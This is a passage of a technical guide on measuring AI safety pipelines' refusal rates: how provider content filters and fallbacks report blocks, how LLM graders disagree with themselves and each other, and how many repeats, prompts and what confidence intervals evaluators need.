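Two of these interfaces, generateContent and the newer Interactions interface, come from Google, but a script written for one can misread the other. Neither returns the blocked text. Switching off the adjustable filters doesn't remove every block. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists a block reason, "PROHIBITED_CONTENT", for a filter that customers can't configure.

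Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that each block normally has a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", though the category can be empty. Evaluators should log it, because a change confined to one category suggests a change in one classifier. The explanation that comes with the block is less useful because its wording isn't stable. Blocks don't show up in error counts, and Anthropic says that its bulk-processing system even gives a blocked request the status "succeeded". Conversely, a 400 error can mean that the input failed a copyright check.

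AWS's filter returns the same action, "GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED", whether it blocks the text or only replaces a person's name with a placeholder and lets the rest through. A script that counts every intervention as a refusal would therefore count an answer with a masked name as a refusal too.

Evaluation software can hide the difference even when the provider reports it. *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool Inspect, warns that a task stopped by a classifier typically scores zero by default, the same as a task the model tried and failed. In a test of whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, a weak model, a cautious model and a strict filter would all produce the same zero. Inspect has an option that turns each block into an error that includes the block's category. Used alone, it stops the whole evaluation at the first block, so the evaluator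 also has to set Inspect to continue after errors.

Filter failures are harder to spot than blocks, because the response may look like an ordinary answer. When Microsoft's filter fails or times out, the unfiltered answer is returned with status code 200 and an ordinary finish reason. The only sign of the failure is the error "content_filter_error" in the filter results. In the constructed pipeline, an output filter that failed this way on 5% of answers would block 38% of answers instead of 40%, and the refusal rate would fall by 0.7 points. A complete outage would lower it by 14 points.

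AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that developers can choose between. The default mode holds back each piece of an answer until the filter has checked it. The faster mode sends the text immediately and checks it in the background, so how much harmful text gets out before the block depends partly on how quickly the filter works at that moment. One run could therefore count as a block and another as a partial answer, even if the answer and the filter's verdict were the same in both.

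Heavy traffic can also raise the refusal rate. If the Anthropic fallback model meant to handle a blocked request is overloaded, the user gets the original block. Anthropic warns that fallbacks can "degrade to refusals under load". So at a busy hour, Anthropic's system may let fewer answers through, whereas Microsoft's may let more through if its filter is slow.

The fallback system also makes repeated runs less independent. Once a fallback model has answered, Anthropic remembers this for about an hour and sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model. It recognizes the conversation by a code computed from the opening text, so a second run of the same prompt might be treated as part of the first conversation and never reach the model the evaluator meant to test. Leaving fallbacks off avoids this problem.

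### With only an API

Most outside evaluators can send prompts and read responses but can't see inside the pipeline. They can still estimate a, m and b from a single set of runs if the provider reports prompt blocks and answer blocks separately. The model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, so the estimate of m also depends on the grader.

An evaluator can study the input filter almost in isolation by limiting the answer to one token, which also takes little compute. The output filter then has almost nothing to judge, so nearly all blocks should come from the input filter. If the system blocks 12 of 20 such requests with the same prompt, the input filter is probably unstable on that prompt.

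The output filter is harder to test because the evaluator can't feed it a chosen text. Asking the model to repeat a saved answer word for word is unreliable, since the input filter may block the saved answer as part of the prompt, and the model may refuse or change the wording. If the provider sells its filter separately, the evaluator can run saved text through it, but its version or settings may differ from those of the filter in the pipeline. OpenAI can return its moderation model's results for both the prompt and the answer along with the answer. These results could help identify borderline texts, but the moderation model isn't necessarily the filter behind the "content_filter" finish reason, which OpenAI uses when it leaves out part of an answer.

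An outside evaluator who has the right filter but never receives blocked answers will misjudge the filter's share of the variation. In the earlier example, a single run would let through five of the ten answers on average, namely the four that the filter never blocks and one of the two that it blocks half the time. If the evaluator replays only those five, the average block rate is 0.10 and the total variance is 0.09. Filter noise is still 0.05, but that is now 56% of the total instead of 20%. The evaluator would attribute most of the variation to the filter, when most of it comes from the model. A provider could prevent this mistake by giving trusted evaluators a mode that logs the filter's verdicts and returns every answer.

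## Graders that disagree with themselves: Japan's evaluation tool and AILuminate

Outside evaluators may never see the answers that a filter blocks, but they control the grader, so they can save every answer it reads and have it grade the same text again. Two studies from 2026 show why they should. In the first, a grader's repeated verdicts on some items were about as inconsistent as coin tosses. In the second, the choice of grader affected the average safety score more than any other part of the test.

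### A grader left at its default

The Japan AI Safety Institute released aisev, an open-source tool for safety evaluations, in September 2025. According to Japan AISI (2026), the tool puts the institute's guides to safety evaluation and red teaming into practice. A language model grades the answers as pass or fail.

Tamba (2026) found in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* that aisev calls its grader without setting a temperature or a seed. The provider then silently applies its default temperature of 1.0, so the grader samples its verdict. On items near the line between pass and fail, identical runs gave different verdicts. Disagreement on a single item reached about 50% over 20 runs, a nearly even split, so a developer who ran the tool once would have gotten a pass or a fail on that item by chance. Larsen's Claude grader, which gave mixed labels to some byte-identical answers, also ran at 1.0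 because the study set no temperature.

Tamba tested whether setting the temperature to zero would stop the flips. The test used 690 calls under seven conditions, covering two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Flips became rarer, but one or two of the seven borderline items still flipped, even with top_k set to 1. That setting lets the software pick only the most likely token, which removes the random draw, so the remaining flips probably come from rounding in the serving stack.

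Seven items are enough to show that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee repeatable grades, but not how often grades change in a whole test. All seven were borderline, and most items in a typical test are not. If a 200-prompt test contained these seven and no other borderline items, two unstable verdicts would affect 1% of the score. But Tamba may have missed some unstable items. The 690 calls average about 99 per condition, or at most 14 per borderline item. An item that gets the minority verdict in 5% of runs has a 49% chance of getting the same verdict in all 14.

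Other graders show the same pattern. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lowered the temperature of two OpenAI graders from 1 to 0. The average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that graders that compare two answers for safety also change their votes at temperature zero. The paper suggests that this may not be a fault, since a tiny numerical difference can change the vote only if the grader rates the two answers as about equally safe. That is a fair point about comparisons, where a tie is a sensible result, but it is less reassuring when the grader has to pass or fail a single answer and a release depends on the total of those grades.

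Noisy grades can still give a useful ranking. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a grader scored 30 saved answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, while the correlation between the average scores and the intended ranking stayed at about 0.88. But this was an easy test of ranking, because the answers came from three levels spaced three points apart and averaging five scores removed much of the noise.

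### Models that reject a temperature setting

The two settings that Tamba tried as a partial fix, temperature and top_k, are becoming unavailable. From Claude Opus 4.7 on, Anthropic's API returns an error for any non-default value of either. Some other companies' models have similar limits. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic grading for programming coursework, found that the GPT-5 models it used required a temperature of at least 1.

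In that study, each of four models graded the work of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, gave 15 students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. GPT-5 gave only three students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by five points. Both the model and the temperature differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. It is still relevant to choosing a grader, because that choice includes both the model and its temperature.

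Readers of published results can miss that the temperature wasn't controlled. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, doesn't set a temperature for reasoning models that don't accept zero, but it still lists their results under temperature zero, marked with an asterisk. A reader who missed the asterisk would mistake a sampled result for a nearly deterministic one.

The newest Claude models also always reason before they answer. Evaluators can't turn this off in Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, so a grader built on either can use different reasoning each time it reaches a verdict. Evaluators can set the reasoning effort, but the default is medium on Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and high on Fable 5.2. A team that moved its grader from one to the other without setting the effort would change both the model and the effort level.

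### Three graders and 141 answers

A grader that always agreed with itself could still disagree with every other grader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured both kinds of disagreement on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons that covers 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech and violent crime. Messing collected four models' answers to 36 of the benchmark's demonstration prompts and removed three refusals, which left 141 saved answers.

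The study has a crossed design, meaning every grader labels every answer under every condition. Three language models graded all 141 answers with five wordings of the grading instructions, eight times per wording. Because all three graded the same answers, the analysis can separate the strictness of a grader from the quality of the answers. If each had graded a different third, a low score from one of them could have meant either a strict grader or a bad batch of answers.

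It does so by splitting the variance of the average score into parts, an extension of the law of total variance to several causes at once. With N answers, M graders and V wordings, the main parts are

Var(average) ≈ σ²_answer / N + σ²_grader / M + σ²_answer×grader / (N·M) + σ²_wording×grader / (V·M)

| Part | Share of variance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 43.8% | Some graders are stricter than others on average |
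| Answer | 20.8% | Some answers in a hazard category are safer than others |
| Answer and grader together | 16.7% | Graders disagree about particular answers, beyond their difference in average strictness |
| Wording and grader together | 12.4% | A new wording makes one grader stricter and another more lenient |
| Everything else | 6.3% | Includes temperature, repeats and the average effect of wording |

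If one grader calls 4% of the answers unsafe and another calls 8% unsafe, the difference counts toward the "grader" part of the variance. If both call 6% unsafe but pick different answers, that disagreement counts toward the "answer and grader together" part. The three parts that involve the grader add up to 73% of the variance. That share stayed between 68% and 83% when any one of the three graders was left out, so no single outlying grader explains the result.

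These shares describe the average over 141 answers, not a single verdict. Averaging reduces the effect of disagreements about particular answers but not the effect of a grader's overall strictness. Reversing the divisions in the formula gives the variances for a single verdict, where the answer-and-grader part is more than 50 times as large as the grader part. A grader's average strictness can therefore cause most of the variation in a benchmark score even though it contributes little to disagreements between two graders about a particular answer.

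A grader's disagreement with itself across repeated runs accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average, but it matters for single verdicts and varies by topic. The variance between repeats ranged from 0.001 for specialized advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. The probability that two runs disagree is twice the variance, so these figures correspond to disagreement on 0.2% and 6.6% of pairs of runs.

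Adding test prompts doesn't correct for a grader's strictness, but the usual standard error is calculated as if prompts were the only source of uncertainty. In Messing's safety and political-ideology tests, standard errors calculated this way were 53% to 70% too small. Using three graders and three wordings, without repeats, would cut the standard error of the AILuminate score by 49% at nine times the cost of a single grading. Using the full set of five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as a single grading and reduce the error by only another 5%.

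The percentages depend on which three graders Messing chose, and adding an unusually strict fourth could raise the grader's share considerably. The percentages also don't describe AILuminate's official scores. Version 1.0 combined several graders, and since version 1.2 MLCommons has used a deterministic grader that it trained itself. A deterministic grader always gives identical text the same grade, but it could still be consistently too strict or too lenient.

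### A benchmark where the answers varied more

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Messing. It tests how well AI products understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and its scores varied more because of the answers than because of the grading. The researchers collected three sets of answers from each of three products and graded each set three times. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points across sets of answers, and 0.15 to 0.18 across regradings of the same set. The first figure was 1.6 to 3.1 times the second, depending on the product. Squaring these ratios to compare variances, as Messing does, gives about 2.6 to 9.6.

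The two studies held different things fixed. Shaik and colleagues always used the same panel of three graders and took the majority vote. If the panel was too strict, it was too strict in all nine gradings of each product, so its strictness didn't appear as variation. Messing used only one saved answer per model and prompt, so that analysis couldn't measure how much new answers would change the score.

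The Office graders also had a narrower task. They only had to decide whether an answer contained a specific claim written by experts, while the AILuminate graders had to decide whether an answer was safe. Even so, changing the Office panel would have changed many verdicts. A panel can be highly repeatable even when its members often disagree. When Shaik and colleagues left out one grader, the other two reached the full panel's verdict on only 78% to 89% of claims.

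An evaluator can therefore ask three separate questions about a grader:

| What the evaluator does | What changes | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns one grader on saved answers | That grader's random choices | Its strictness |
| Swaps one grader for another on saved answers | Strictness and disagreements about particular answers | Errors that both graders make |
| Regrades with a fixed panel | What is left of the graders' random choices after the vote | The panel's strictness |

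### Two tests of this explanation

If this explanation is right, the choice of grader should be the main source of variance when one grader scores every answer, and should add none when a fixed panel does. We can check this with data from *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), in which five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a general conversation test, ten times each. The same five models then graded every answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the variance of the average score for one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, with one answer per question, calculated from the paper's variance estimates.

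| Source of variance | One grader, chosen at random | All five graders |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 0.947 | 0 |
| Questions | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Sampling of answers | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Remaining grading noise | 0.019 | 0.004 |

The choice of grader accounts for 96% of the variance when one grader is used, but none of it when all five are used. The drop to zero is partly a matter of definition, because Zhu and colleagues treat the panel's average as the correct score. A bias that all five graders share would remain in the score without adding variance.

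The data don't support the broader claim that answers vary more than grades once the panel is fixed. The two sources of variance were about equal for Qwen, and the estimated variance from sampling answers was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. "Remaining grading noise" also includes disagreements about particular answers, many of which would recur on a rerun, so it overstates how much a fixed panel varies. Even so, the Office ratio of 1.6 to 3.1 may not hold for other evaluators' tests.

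Running five graders on every answer takes five times as many gradings as running one, so Zhu and colleagues propose rotating them. The first answer goes to the first grader, the second to the next, and so on, until each has graded an equal share. Their average differences in strictness then cancel, even though each answer is graded only once. With five gradings per question, one randomly chosen grader disagreed with the panel about the best model in 51.3% of trials, and rotation reduced this to 20.0%. In a test of flakiness, however, each prompt should keep the same grader on every run, because a change of grader could otherwise look like a change in the pipeline.

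The second test, in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), compares rerunning one grader with switching to another. Four graders, all at temperature zero on the same cloud platform, each judged saved answers from ten models ten times. On Arena-Hard, where graders compare each answer with a fixed reference answer, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts. The rate was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the highest of the four. The true rates may be higher, because the platform could have returned some stored verdicts instead of computing new ones.

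On items where Gemini's grade ever changed, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which implies that its grade stayed the same on roughly seven items in eight. These changes largely canceled out in the average, and the same models made up Gemini's top three and top five in all ten runs. For the two Claude Sonnet graders, however, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

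Switching graders had a larger effect than rerunning Gemini. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Sonnet graders ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, though a length limit cut off some answers and may have affected this. Ayyagari also listed 15 results that an informed reader would expect, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every rerun of Gemini, but only eight held for every grader that tested them. Ayyagari's graders judged quality rather than safety, but the result fits the explanation. A ranking that looks settled after rerunning one grader may change with another grader.

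### Regrading saved answers

To measure a grader's noise, an evaluator can save the answers from one run and grade each of them at least five times, the minimum that Ayyagari recommends. The model version, instructions and reasoning effort should stay the same. If the grader labels an answer "refused" in k of R gradings and "answered" in the rest, the share of pairs of gradings that disagree is

d = 2k(R − k) / (R(R − 1))

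Suppose the evaluator grades 200 saved answers five times each. The grader is unanimous on 184 answers, splits four to one on ten, and splits three to two on six, which gives d values of 0, 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. The average d over all 200 answers is 0.038, and half of that, 0.019, is the grader's average variance on a single answer. If the evaluator had graded each answer only once, the grader alone would have given the refusal rate a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so a pipeline with a true rate of 94.5% could score above a pass mark of 95%.

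Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report the grader's disagreement alongside the score. In this example, the tool would report a self-disagreement of 3.8% and the number of gradings behind it. It should also report the disagreement with a second grader, preferably from another company, because a grader that is always too lenient has a self-disagreement of zero. Messing suggests recalibrating or removing a grader that is much stricter than the others on average, and having someone look at any particular answers that graders disagree about.

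Missing verdicts need a separate count. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of Gemini's replies contained no readable verdict because they exceeded the length limit. Requiring a fixed output format solved nearly all of these cases. To get that format from the Claude graders, Ayyagari forced the model to call a tool that accepted only valid verdicts. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject forced tool calls, and Anthropic recommends structured outputs instead. These models' reasoning also counts toward the length limit, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, so a grader with room for only a one-word verdict may stop before writing it.

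Taking the majority label from repeated gradings makes the results for some unstable answers more consistent. If a grader gives an answer the same label 70% of the time, the majority of five gradings will match that label 84% of the time. But if it gives each label half the time, the majority is equally likely to be either label, however many gradings are run. People should read the evenly split answers, along with any on which two graders consistently disagree.

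In the example, the grader split on 16 of the 200 answers, so those 16 would go to a person. This would miss some borderline answers, since an answer that gets the minority label 10% of the time has only a 41% chance of producing a split in five gradings. The person should therefore also read a random sample of the answers with unanimous grades, a step missing from the review of Kadadekar's flips.

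People also disagree about borderline answers, and a small team may not have time to read them all, so the evaluator can report a range. If 170 of the 184 unanimous labels are refusals, the refusal rate is 85% if none of the 16 split answers count as refusals and 93% if all of them do. The split answers decide the result if the pass mark is 90%, but nobody needs to settle them if it is 95%, because the pipeline fails on these labels either way.

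## How many repeats a refusal rate needs: a 500-prompt test worked through

Even with a perfectly consistent grader, the refusal rate changes from run to run if the model samples its answers. Repeating the prompts reduces this variation, but the number of repeats evaluators need depends on how they will use the rate.

Suppose a team has 500 harmful prompts. Its pipeline always refuses 450 of them and refuses each of the other 50 half the time, so the long-run refusal rate is 95%. The table shows what four goals would require, each with 95% confidence.

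| Goal | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Two tests on the same prompts give rates within 0.5 points of each other | 16 repeats of every prompt |
| The measured rate is within 0.5 points of the rate for all prompts of this kind | About 7,300 different prompts, run once each |
| The majority verdict on a prompt is stable | 3 repeats if the pipeline refuses it 90% of the time, about 65 at 60%, and no number at 50% |
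| The failure rate on a prompt is below 1% | 299 runs without a failure |

### Where the variance comes from

Let p be the probability that the pipeline refuses a given prompt on one run. The evaluator runs n prompts k times each and spreads the repeats evenly over s sessions, such as days. Three things then move the measured rate:

- **Choice of prompts.** Another sample of n prompts would have a different average p. This adds the variance of p between prompts, σ²_prompt, divided by n.
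- **Sampling.** A single verdict on a prompt has variance p(1 − p), and the rate averages nk of them.
- **Sessions.** If something shifts the whole pipeline from one session to the next, the rate averages s of these shifts.

The three are independent, so their variances add up:

Var(rate) = σ²_prompt / n + mean[p(1 − p)] / (nk) + σ²_session / s

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the first two terms from the law of total variance. The prompt term matters only for conclusions about prompts outside the test. Two tests on the same 500 prompts average the same 500 values of p, so the term drops out.

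The formula leaves out the grader's strictness. For AILuminate, Messing estimates that using fewer answers and more graders would cut the standard error by 9% at the same cost.

In the example, p is 1 for 90% of prompts and 0.5 for the other 10%. The variance between prompts is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225, and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025.

### The same rate on the same prompts

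With fixed prompts and no session effect, one run has a variance of 0.025/500 and a standard deviation of 0.71 points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1 point, so 95% of the time they differ by no more than about 2 points. To keep two averages within d of each other 95% of the time, each needs

k = 2 × 1.96² × mean[p(1 − p)] / (n d²)

repeats. For d = 0.005, or half a point, this gives 15.4, so 16 repeats. With 100 borderline prompts instead of 50, it would be 31.

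The evaluator doesn't know p in advance and has to estimate the mean of p(1 − p) from a few repeats. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends calculating the variance of the verdicts on each prompt and averaging over prompts. The more obvious method, running the whole test five times and taking the standard deviation of the five scores, wastes most of the data. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the whole-test estimate was about 500 times that of the per-prompt estimate. The whole-test estimate typically misses the true variance by about 70%, and the per-prompt estimate by about 3%.

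Coding agents vary much more than the pipeline in this example. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each with two agent programs and at two temperatures. They ran each set-up ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. The ranges of 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned earlier are the gaps between the best and worst of ten runs. They exaggerate the usual gap between two runs, because the average gap between the extremes of ten draws is about three standard deviations. The standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median standard deviation, two runs differ by 1.7 points on average and by no more than 4.2 points 95% of the time. That is as much variation as if 45% of the tasks were coin tosses, compared with 10% of the prompts in the example.

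Detecting a real change takes more repeats than reproducing a rate. With 16 repeats per version, the team in the example would notice a true half-point change only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size Δ at the usual 5% significance level, Bjarnason and colleagues use

k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. The team would need 32 repeats of each version for a half-point change and 8 for a one-point change. For a coding agent with the median σ of 1.5 points, a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and a one-point improvement takes 36. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from a single run.

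### Why not lower the temperature?

In the 60,000 runs, setting the temperature to zero did not remove the sampling term. The standard deviation at zero was never smaller than at the model's normal setting. In one pair of runs at zero, the agent wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. It then looked in different places, and only the second run solved the task.

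The lower temperature also changed what the test measured. The coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, using the same agent program.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because doing so can turn that noise into variance between prompts. In the 500-prompt test, a repeatable model at temperature zero would always refuse or always answer each of the 50 borderline prompts. If it refused half of them, the refusal rate would still be 95% and would be the same in every run. But the variance between prompts would rise from 0.0225 to 0.0475, and more repeats could not reduce it.

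### More sessions

Suppose the pipeline's refusal rate also shifts from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point, perhaps because the provider sends requests to different servers. If the team runs all 16 repeats on one day, their average refusal rate has a standard deviation of 1.02 points, almost all of it from the day-to-day shift. Two such tests on different days can differ by up to 2.8 points.

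Running one repeat on each of 16 days uses the same number of runs and lowers the standard deviation to 0.31 points. Two tests would then agree to within about 0.85 points. Agreement to within half a point would take 47 days at one repeat a day, and at least 31 days however many repeats were run each day. A team without that much time can still compare two versions of its pipeline by interleaving their runs.

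The formula assumes that a session shifts the refusal probabilities of all prompts together. If a session mainly affects a few borderline prompts, the average refusal rate will change less, but repeats on the same day still won't reveal the change.

### A rate for prompts outside the test

Users will send requests other than the team's 500 prompts, so the choice of prompts also matters. If the 500 are a random sample of the requests the team cares about, that choice contributes a standard deviation of 0.67 points. The total standard deviation is 0.97 points with one run per prompt, 0.69 with 16 and 0.67 with unlimited repeats. Using the 8,000 runs from 16 repeats on 8,000 different prompts instead would lower the total to 0.24.

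Repeats are still worthwhile when prompts are expensive. If writing and checking a new prompt costs c times as much as running one, the lowest variance for a given budget comes from

k = √(c × mean[p(1 − p)] / σ²_prompt)

With c = 20, the team should run each prompt about five times. In a similar example from Miller, the difficulty of the test questions is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

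A set of 500 prompts may contain much less information than it seems. Many safety sets reuse a few jailbreak templates or reword the same request. With m prompts per source and a correlation of ρ between prompts from the same source, the prompt term grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the team's prompts are 50 requests worded ten ways each, and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The choice of prompts then adds 1.6 points instead of 0.67.

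Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on two benchmarks. The standard deviation of the score on 100 mathematics problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from only 10 templates, because versions of the same problem were nearly interchangeable (ρ = 0.74). Tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench were much less alike (median ρ of about 0.03), and taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Neither benchmark is about safety, so a safety team would have to estimate ρ from its own earlier results.

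Standard errors can account for groups of related prompts, and Miller found that doing so tripled them on one reading test. But the correction needs enough groups. When Qiu estimated 95% intervals by resampling whole groups, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. With one project they never did, because every resample was the same. Widening the usual interval with a ρ estimated from other data worked much better.

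### Confidence intervals

The usual 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a single run of the 500 prompts gives 475 refusals, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/500), and the interval runs from 93.1% to 96.9%. This interval includes the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so it applies to new prompts.

With repeats, the standard error is 0.69 points for new prompts and 0.18 for the same prompts. Putting all 8,000 verdicts into the earlier formula gives 0.24, which is wrong for both. It is too low for new prompts because 16 verdicts on one prompt aren't 16 independent prompts. For new prompts, Miller averages the verdicts on each prompt first and calculates the standard error from the 500 averages.

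The usual interval also fails for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The worst case for a safety team is a perfect result, such as a pipeline refusing all 50 prompts in a test, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

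Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval, for a measured rate r and z = 1.96, is

[r + z²/(2n) ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 50 refusals out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every refusal rate as equally likely has a lower end of 93.0%. For 475 refusals out of 500, the Wilson interval is 92.7% to 96.6%, and the choice of method makes little difference. Both methods assume independent verdicts, so neither corrects for related prompts or repeated runs.

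### Comparing two versions

Say the team changes its system prompt, and the pipeline now refuses the 50 borderline prompts 60% of the time instead of 50%. The true rate rises from 95% to 96%. The team could compare the two overall rates or average the per-prompt changes. The table gives the standard error of the difference under each method.

| Method | One run per version | 16 repeats per version |
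|---|---|---|
| Compare the overall rates | 1.31 points | 0.89 points |
| Compare prompt by prompt | 1.00 points | 0.28 points |

A difference has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so only the combination of pairing and repeats is likely to detect the one-point change. Pairing removes most of the prompt term because the old and new versions always refuse mostly the same prompts. Repeats then reduce the remaining variation. Wang found the same pattern across many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference fell from 11 points to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the gain for refusals might differ.

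Without repeats, a paired comparison can still rank two models in the wrong order. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared versions of a model on 200 prompts at temperature zero. In one run, the baseline gave 14 unsafe answers and a version trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, gave 20. In another run of the same two files, the GRPO version looked safer than the baseline. The main comparison therefore used eight answers per prompt.

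Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval for small paired tests. In their simulations, the standard paired interval was too narrow when there were few questions.

### A verdict on each prompt

A team that wants to repair its pipeline needs to know which prompts are the problem. Larsen's advice to collect three answers per prompt, or ten before a deployment decision, was about the majority label. That label needs fewer repeats to be reliable the further p is from one half. When p is close to one half, the majority of k runs has a 95% chance of matching the pipeline's more common verdict if k is roughly 2.7 × p(1 − p)/(p − 0.5)². The first three rows of the table use exact values instead of this approximation.

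| Refusal probability | Repeats for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 15 |
| 0.6 | About 65 |
| 0.55 | About 270 |
| 0.5 | No number is enough |

At p = 0.5, the majority verdict is a coin toss, just as it is for an evenly split grader. Two teams that each run the prompt 10,001 times will still disagree about it half the time, although both will measure a refusal probability very close to 50%.

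The team should therefore label such prompts "borderline" and report the measured refusal probability, p. With 10 refusals in 20 runs, the Wilson interval for p is 30% to 70%, which is enough to know that users will sometimes get an answer. With 20 refusals in 20 runs, p is above 86% with 95% confidence.

Agents often succeed at a task in one run and fail it in another. With one agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts and 52.9% in at least one, so it gave mixed results on 37.4% of tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, describes a task on which one agent scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. If scores on a harmful task varied this much, a single run could make the agent look either nearly harmless or very capable.

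### Ruling out rare failures

Some failures are serious enough that even one in a hundred is too many. If a prompt draws a harmful answer with probability q, the chance of no harmful answer in N independent runs is (1 − q)^N. To rule out q = 1% with 95% confidence, this has to be below 5%:

0.99^N < 0.05, so N ≥ 299

Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% or higher takes 2,995 clean runs. In general, N clean runs rule out failure rates above about 3/N. Kaur (2026) applies this bound to safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench rules out an average failure rate above 0.57% for similar prompts.

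Statistical software may show a higher limit if it uses the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) does. This interval normally has two sides and splits the 5% between them. After 299 clean runs, its upper limit is 1.2%, and getting that below 1% takes 368 clean runs. Its lower limit is zero whenever there are no failures, so a clean test can't rule out a failure rate of zero.

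If one run fails, the team needs 473 runs in total with no second failure. It has to choose 473 beforehand, because extending a test after a failure is a milder version of retrying it until it passes. A team that plans 299 runs and extends to 473 only after a failure has a 7.6% chance of passing a pipeline that fails 1% of the time, instead of 5%.

Running each of 500 prompts once without a failure bounds only their average failure rate, at 0.6%, so one of them could still fail half the time. Establishing a 1% limit separately for each of the 450 prompts that the example pipeline refuses reliably would take 134,550 runs, or 299 per prompt. Even then, if all 450 failed 1% of the time, about 22 would by luck show no failures.

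Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. After 520 clean prompts, the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur argues that for very rare failures, evaluators should look for better tests instead of running more prompts. If a skilled attack would succeed 90% of the time against a weak pipeline and 10% of the time against a strong one, one failed attack favors the strong pipeline as much as about 4,400 clean prompts favor a failure rate of 0.05% over 0.1%. Those success rates are hypothetical, and a real team would have to show that its attack separates weak and strong pipelines that well.

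### 90 prompts, up to 100 times each

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrows an idea from electronics, where engineers run components hot to make faults appear sooner. The method repeats each prompt at several sampling temperatures and estimates the probability that an answer fails. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts from 18 risk categories and ran each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

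The estimates settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt, and Broadwater suggests that testing can stop there, but there is no mathematical threshold. For a prompt at p = 0.5, the standard deviation of the estimate is 11 percentage points after 20 runs, 7 after 50 and 5 after 100. Whether 20 runs are enough depends on the accuracy the team needs.

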